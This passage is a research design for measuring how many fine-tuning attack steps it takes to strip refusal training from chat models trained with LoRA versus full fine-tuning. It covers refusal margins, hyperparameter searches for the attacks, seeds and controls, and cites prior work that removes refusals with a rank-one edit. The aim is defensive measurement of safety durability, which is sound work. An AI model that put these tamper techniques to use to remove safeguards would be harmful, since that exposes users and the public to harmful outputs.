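Two models can refuse equally often but with different firmness. A useful measure of firmness is the refusal margin,

$$m(x) = \log\frac{p(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{p(\text{comply}\mid x)},$$

for a harmful request $x$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose an attack removes 0.1 nats of margin at every step. A model that starts with a margin of 4 nats reaches even odds of complying after 40 steps, and one that starts with 8 nats takes 80. If the first model had learned its refusals with LoRA and the second by full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning would seem to make safety twice as durable, although rank had no effect.

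A test of refusals could easily miss this difference. The two margins correspond to refusal rates of 98.2% and 99.97%. In a test of 100 requests with independent outcomes, the weaker model would refuse all 100 about one time in six.

The apparent margin also depends on the test. If we treat attack success rates as probabilities of complying, the two Qwen models that Mou and colleagues trained on refusals are 5.1 nats apart on WildJailbreak. On SG-Bench, another set of jailbreaks, the rates were 0.08% with full fine-tuning and 0.85% with LoRA, a gap of 2.4 nats. At 0.1 nats a step, the gap is 51 steps on WildJailbreak and 24 on SG-Bench.

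An average margin can also hide variation between requests. If every request has a margin of 6 nats, the model reaches even odds on all of them at step 60. If half the requests have a margin of 2 nats and half have 10, the average is the same, but the model reaches even odds on the weaker half at step 20. The experiment should therefore compare the whole distribution of margins over requests that appear in neither the safety training nor the attack.

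Researchers can compare the log-probabilities of a fixed set of refusals and compliant openings, since nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible refusals. The set needs varied wording, because a model trained on one stock refusal may give that sentence a very high probability without refusing more firmly in general. Researchers could check the results against sampled replies.

### What to match and what to measure

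The simplest way to match margins is to save checkpoints during safety training at, for example, 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats, then attack each one. For each method, we can then plot how many steps it takes to remove the safety training against the margin. If only the margin matters, the curves for full fine-tuning and LoRA will coincide.

Three other quantities need recording at each checkpoint:

- **Distance from the starting model's outputs.** The KL divergence on harmful requests shows how far safety training moved the replies it was meant to change. The divergence on ordinary requests shows the side effects.
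- **Update size.** An adapter may need a larger update than full fine-tuning to reach the same margin.
- **Training tokens.** *LoX* found that models trained on more safety examples often kept more of their safety, so every method should use the same set of examples.

No design can match everything at once. Altaf ran into a simpler form of this problem when he compared training on code with training on instructions. When he matched tokens, the code runs took 2.6 to 2.7 times fewer optimizer steps, and when he matched steps, they used 2.5 to 2.7 times more tokens. Matching tokens gave measurably different updates from matching steps.

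Whether to compare the methods at equal tokens or at equal refusal margins depends on the purpose. A developer with a fixed dataset wants to know which method gives more durable safety for the same tokens, even if the advantage comes entirely from firmer refusals. Settling the dispute about rank requires a comparison at equal margins. Running both would show whether an advantage at equal tokens disappears when the refusals are equally firm.

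### Attacks that are tuned equally well

An attack with a poor learning rate can make any safety training look durable. The most useful published protocol for avoiding this is in *TamperBench*, where Hossain and colleagues ran a 40-trial search for each model and attack. The search samples learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 0.001. It also varies the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank.

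Their additional tests suggest that expanding the search to more harmful data would help more than adding optimizers. Adding two other optimizers did not produce a stronger attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Increasing the harmful data from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

To measure steps to removal, the protocol's search should target the fewest steps to a stated level of compliance instead of the greatest final harm, keeping the 10% limit on lost general ability. Researchers should run the search on one model of each kind, then apply the best settings to models trained with other seeds, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

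The best attack may also break every model too quickly for the number of steps to reveal a difference between them. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed within about four steps. A second run at a tenth of the tuned learning rate would spread the failure over more steps.

### Recording the whole decline

*A Few Steps Further*, by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), is a good example of how to record an attack over time. They applied six defences to each of four chat models, then attacked the defended models with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. They tested each model at 21 checkpoints, used three learning rates, and ran the same attack on the undefended models for comparison. They varied the safety training and the attack's length, but always attacked with LoRA.

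All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527 out of 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. As in *TamperBench*, final scores this close cannot show whether some defences delayed the attack longer than others.

Zloczower and colleagues' schedule would need changes to give exact step counts. The learning rate increased during the first 337 steps. If it rose linearly, the first 100 steps moved the weights only about as far as 15 steps at the full rate. The researchers caution that the early checkpoints don't show how little training an attacker with a shorter schedule would need. A constant rate would avoid this problem. The checkpoints were also about 50% apart on average, so a model that failed at step 40 and one that failed at step 55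 could look the same. Calculating refusal margins takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write replies, so future experiments could measure them every few steps and generate full replies less often.

Harmfulness does not always rise steadily either. On one defended Qwen3 model it peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while the model's general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Steps to removal can be defined as the first step at which the model fulfils half of the harmful requests, provided that it still does so at the next checkpoint and remains capable. If a model never meets these conditions, the result is "more than" the number of steps in the attack.

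Experiments should vary the number of different harmful examples separately from the number of steps. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) offers a suitable grid of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, with three seeds for each combination. It tests rank-16 LoRA attacks on six released chat models, so it changes the attack but not the models' original safety training.

### How many seeds

The results of LoRA training can depend heavily on the random seed. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, one LoRA run scored 77.71% at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe and another scored 84.59%, while all 15 full fine-tuning runs scored between 83.90% and 85.17%. A study with one seed per method could therefore have found a tie or a gap of seven points. Classification is a different task from refusal, but seeds matter for attacks too. Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier re-examination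 of two defences in which changes to the seed, training software, schedule, prompt format or data overturned the original conclusions.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the step counts vary, which nobody has measured for this design. If they typically vary by about 30% between seeds, four or five seeds per method would usually be enough to detect a doubling of steps to removal, and about ten would detect a 50% increase. Showing that two methods are equally durable takes more seeds, about 30 to establish that their average step counts are within 25% of each other. Confirming the symptom reading therefore takes more seeds than confirming the cause reading, and a three-seed study that found "no significant difference" would do little to support the symptom reading.

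### Separating rank from the path of training

LoRA and full fine-tuning differ not only in the rank they allow but also in how the weights move during training. A comparison of four kinds of model can separate the two effects:

| | Low rank | High rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained by full fine-tuning** | The full update, cut to its eight strongest directions | The full update |
| **Trained with LoRA** | An adapter with $r = 8$ | An adapter with $r$ equal to the full rank of the matrix |

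A difference between the columns would suggest that rank affects robustness, and a difference between the rows would suggest that the training path does. The high-rank adapter could still learn an update concentrated in a few directions, so researchers would have to check the update's stable rank before treating it as a high-rank case. The truncated update should still produce refusals, since in *LoX* six directions were enough to reproduce the refusals of one fully fine-tuned model.

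Reducing an update's rank also makes the update smaller. The update in the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, has size $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$. Keeping only its strongest direction reduces the size to 10. Multiplying that direction by 1.41 restores the original size, but may also make the refusals firmer. One scaling factor usually can't match both the size and the refusal margin of the original update, so the experiment needs two versions, one matched on size and one on margin.

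The comparison also needs a control model in which the whole update has been shrunk evenly. Altaf showed why, using the update that turns the Qwen3-0.6B base model into a chat model. Halving all but the update's strongest directions changed accuracy on school mathematics by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Shrinking every direction evenly until the update was equally small raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Without this control, a researcher could attribute an effect to the update's rank when its size was the cause.

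Researchers could test the effect of size directly by multiplying each safety update by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 before the attack. Scaling changes the update's size and usually the margin, but never the rank. If steps to removal rise with the multiplier in the same way for a rank-1 adapter and a full update, rank is probably not what protects the model. The edited weights should stay in 32-bit precision, because rounding to 16 bits erased 88% of one small edit that Altaf tried.

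The timing of a safety edit can matter even when its rank is fixed. In *Turning the Spell Around*, a rank-one edit preserved nearly all refusals when applied before benign LoRA training. When it was applied afterwards, the refusal rate was only 85.5%, perhaps because the edit had to restore refusals that training had already weakened.

The attacker's starting point should also be tested, since Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they compared separate and shared adapters. A cleaner experiment would merge the safety update into the model in every case, then give the attacker a new rank-8 adapter that starts either in random directions or in the eight strongest input directions of the safety update. The same test can be run on fully fine-tuned models. If starting in those eight directions speeds up the attack much more when the safety update is low-rank, that would support the cancellation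 argument.

### Controls

Safety training may be fragile for reasons unrelated to safety. Researchers could test this by training a harmless habit into the same checkpoint, such as answering geography questions in French, and then training the model to answer them in English again. If the habit disappears as quickly as refusals with the same starting margin, small changes of behaviour are fragile in general. If refusals disappear much sooner, the difference needs an explanation specific to safety, perhaps the influence of pre-training text in which people simply answer questions.

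Another control is to run the same training without the safety content. With a preference objective, researchers can swap the refusal and the harmful answer in a random half of the pairs, as Altaf did with ordinary preferences. With supervised training, they can replace the refusal examples with ordinary requests and answers. The resulting models should not learn to refuse, but their updates show what rank and size the training produces by itself. Attacking these models also shows whether earlier training slows the learning of harmful answers even when it has no safety content.

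Finally, one set of runs should replace the attack with benign fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should choose the settings for this training by how well the model learns its task, as a customer would. They trained four chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets for five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then declined, while task accuracy was usually best at the end. Stopping after one epoch would therefore have overstated the damage most customers would see.

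They also found that, after training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic safety judge classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The benign runs should therefore use tasks with full written answers, filter out incoherent replies and compare at least two judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of judge or of safety questions could change the conclusion.

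### What the possible results would mean

Except in the last row, the comparisons in the table are between models with equal refusal margins.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Higher-rank safety takes more steps to remove under both attacks, at equal update size, and cutting a full update to eight directions shortens its life | Cause reading |
| Steps to removal are the same at every rank, but more varied training examples increase them even at rank 1 | Symptom reading |
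| Steps to removal rise with update size at every rank, and ranks differ only when sizes do | Update size alone |
| Higher-rank safety lasts longer against LoRA but not against full fine-tuning | Interaction between the installing and attacking methods, as the cancellation argument predicts |
| Safety trained with LoRA and by full fine-tuning differs in durability even at equal rank and size | An effect of the training path |
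| One method's safety lasts longer at equal training tokens but not at equal margins | Firmer refusals, not rank |

The second row needs an extra set of runs with different examples. The examples designed by Qi and colleagues, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, would be a good choice. Without these runs, equal step counts would be evidence against the cause reading but wouldn't show that the data are responsible.

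Whether full fine-tuning or LoRA produces more robust safety training may depend on the attack method. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the TAR defence, tested it against 26 attacks on its biosecurity safeguards. The attacks differed in optimizer, learning rate, data and length, and some trained all the weights while others used methods such as LoRA. TAR's protection varied against the LoRA-type attacks and against some unfamiliar learning rates. Safety training can therefore resist one kind of update well and another poorly, so a comparison that uses only one attack method could be misleading.

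The results may also be mixed, with rank having a small effect at equal margins and firmness having a large one. The useful result would then be the size of each effect.

### Cost and limits

A small version of the experiment could run on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Altaf used one to fully fine-tune a model with half a billion weights on 10,000 examples for three epochs, which took 2.8 hours. At that speed, training 25 models, five seeds for each of the five installation methods, would take about 70 hours. Trying 40 settings for each of the two attacks on one model of each kind would take 400 runs of up to 1,000 steps, or about 600 hours. Running both attacks on four checkpoints of every model, at the tuned learning rate and at a tenth of it, would take another 600 hours. The total is 1,270 hours, or 53 days, not counting the time to generate and judge replies or to run the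 additional tests and controls. A model with 7 or 8 billion weights would need roughly 15 times as much computation, which a university group with shared hardware could still manage.

Results from a model with half a billion weights might not hold for larger models, since even the stable rank of an update varies between models. A sensible compromise is to run the full design on a small model and repeat the most informative comparisons on a larger one.

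Released chat models cannot replace models trained for the experiment. Their safety training is poorly documented, and the difference between a chat model and its base model includes everything else the company trained it to do. *CSULoRA* (2026) uses that difference to correct adapters after training, but acknowledges that the difference may be noisy, incomplete and mixed with changes unrelated to safety. OLMo 2 is better documented, but its published safety training follows one recipe and has no LoRA version for comparison.

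The core experiment also uses supervised training, while companies often add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own replies. Two reinforcement learning runs therefore never train on exactly the same tokens. Reinforcement learning may also keep the model closer to its starting behaviour, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for ordinary tasks. Testing it would require a separate set of runs, matched on margin and on distance from the starting model.

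Attackers can run more than 40 trials and use methods outside the experiment. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from released models with a rank-one edit and no further training, so a model could keep its refusals through thousands of attack steps and still lose them to an edit. The number of steps to removal measures resistance to one family of attacks. It can settle whether rank affects that resistance, but a high count would not establish that a model is safe to release.
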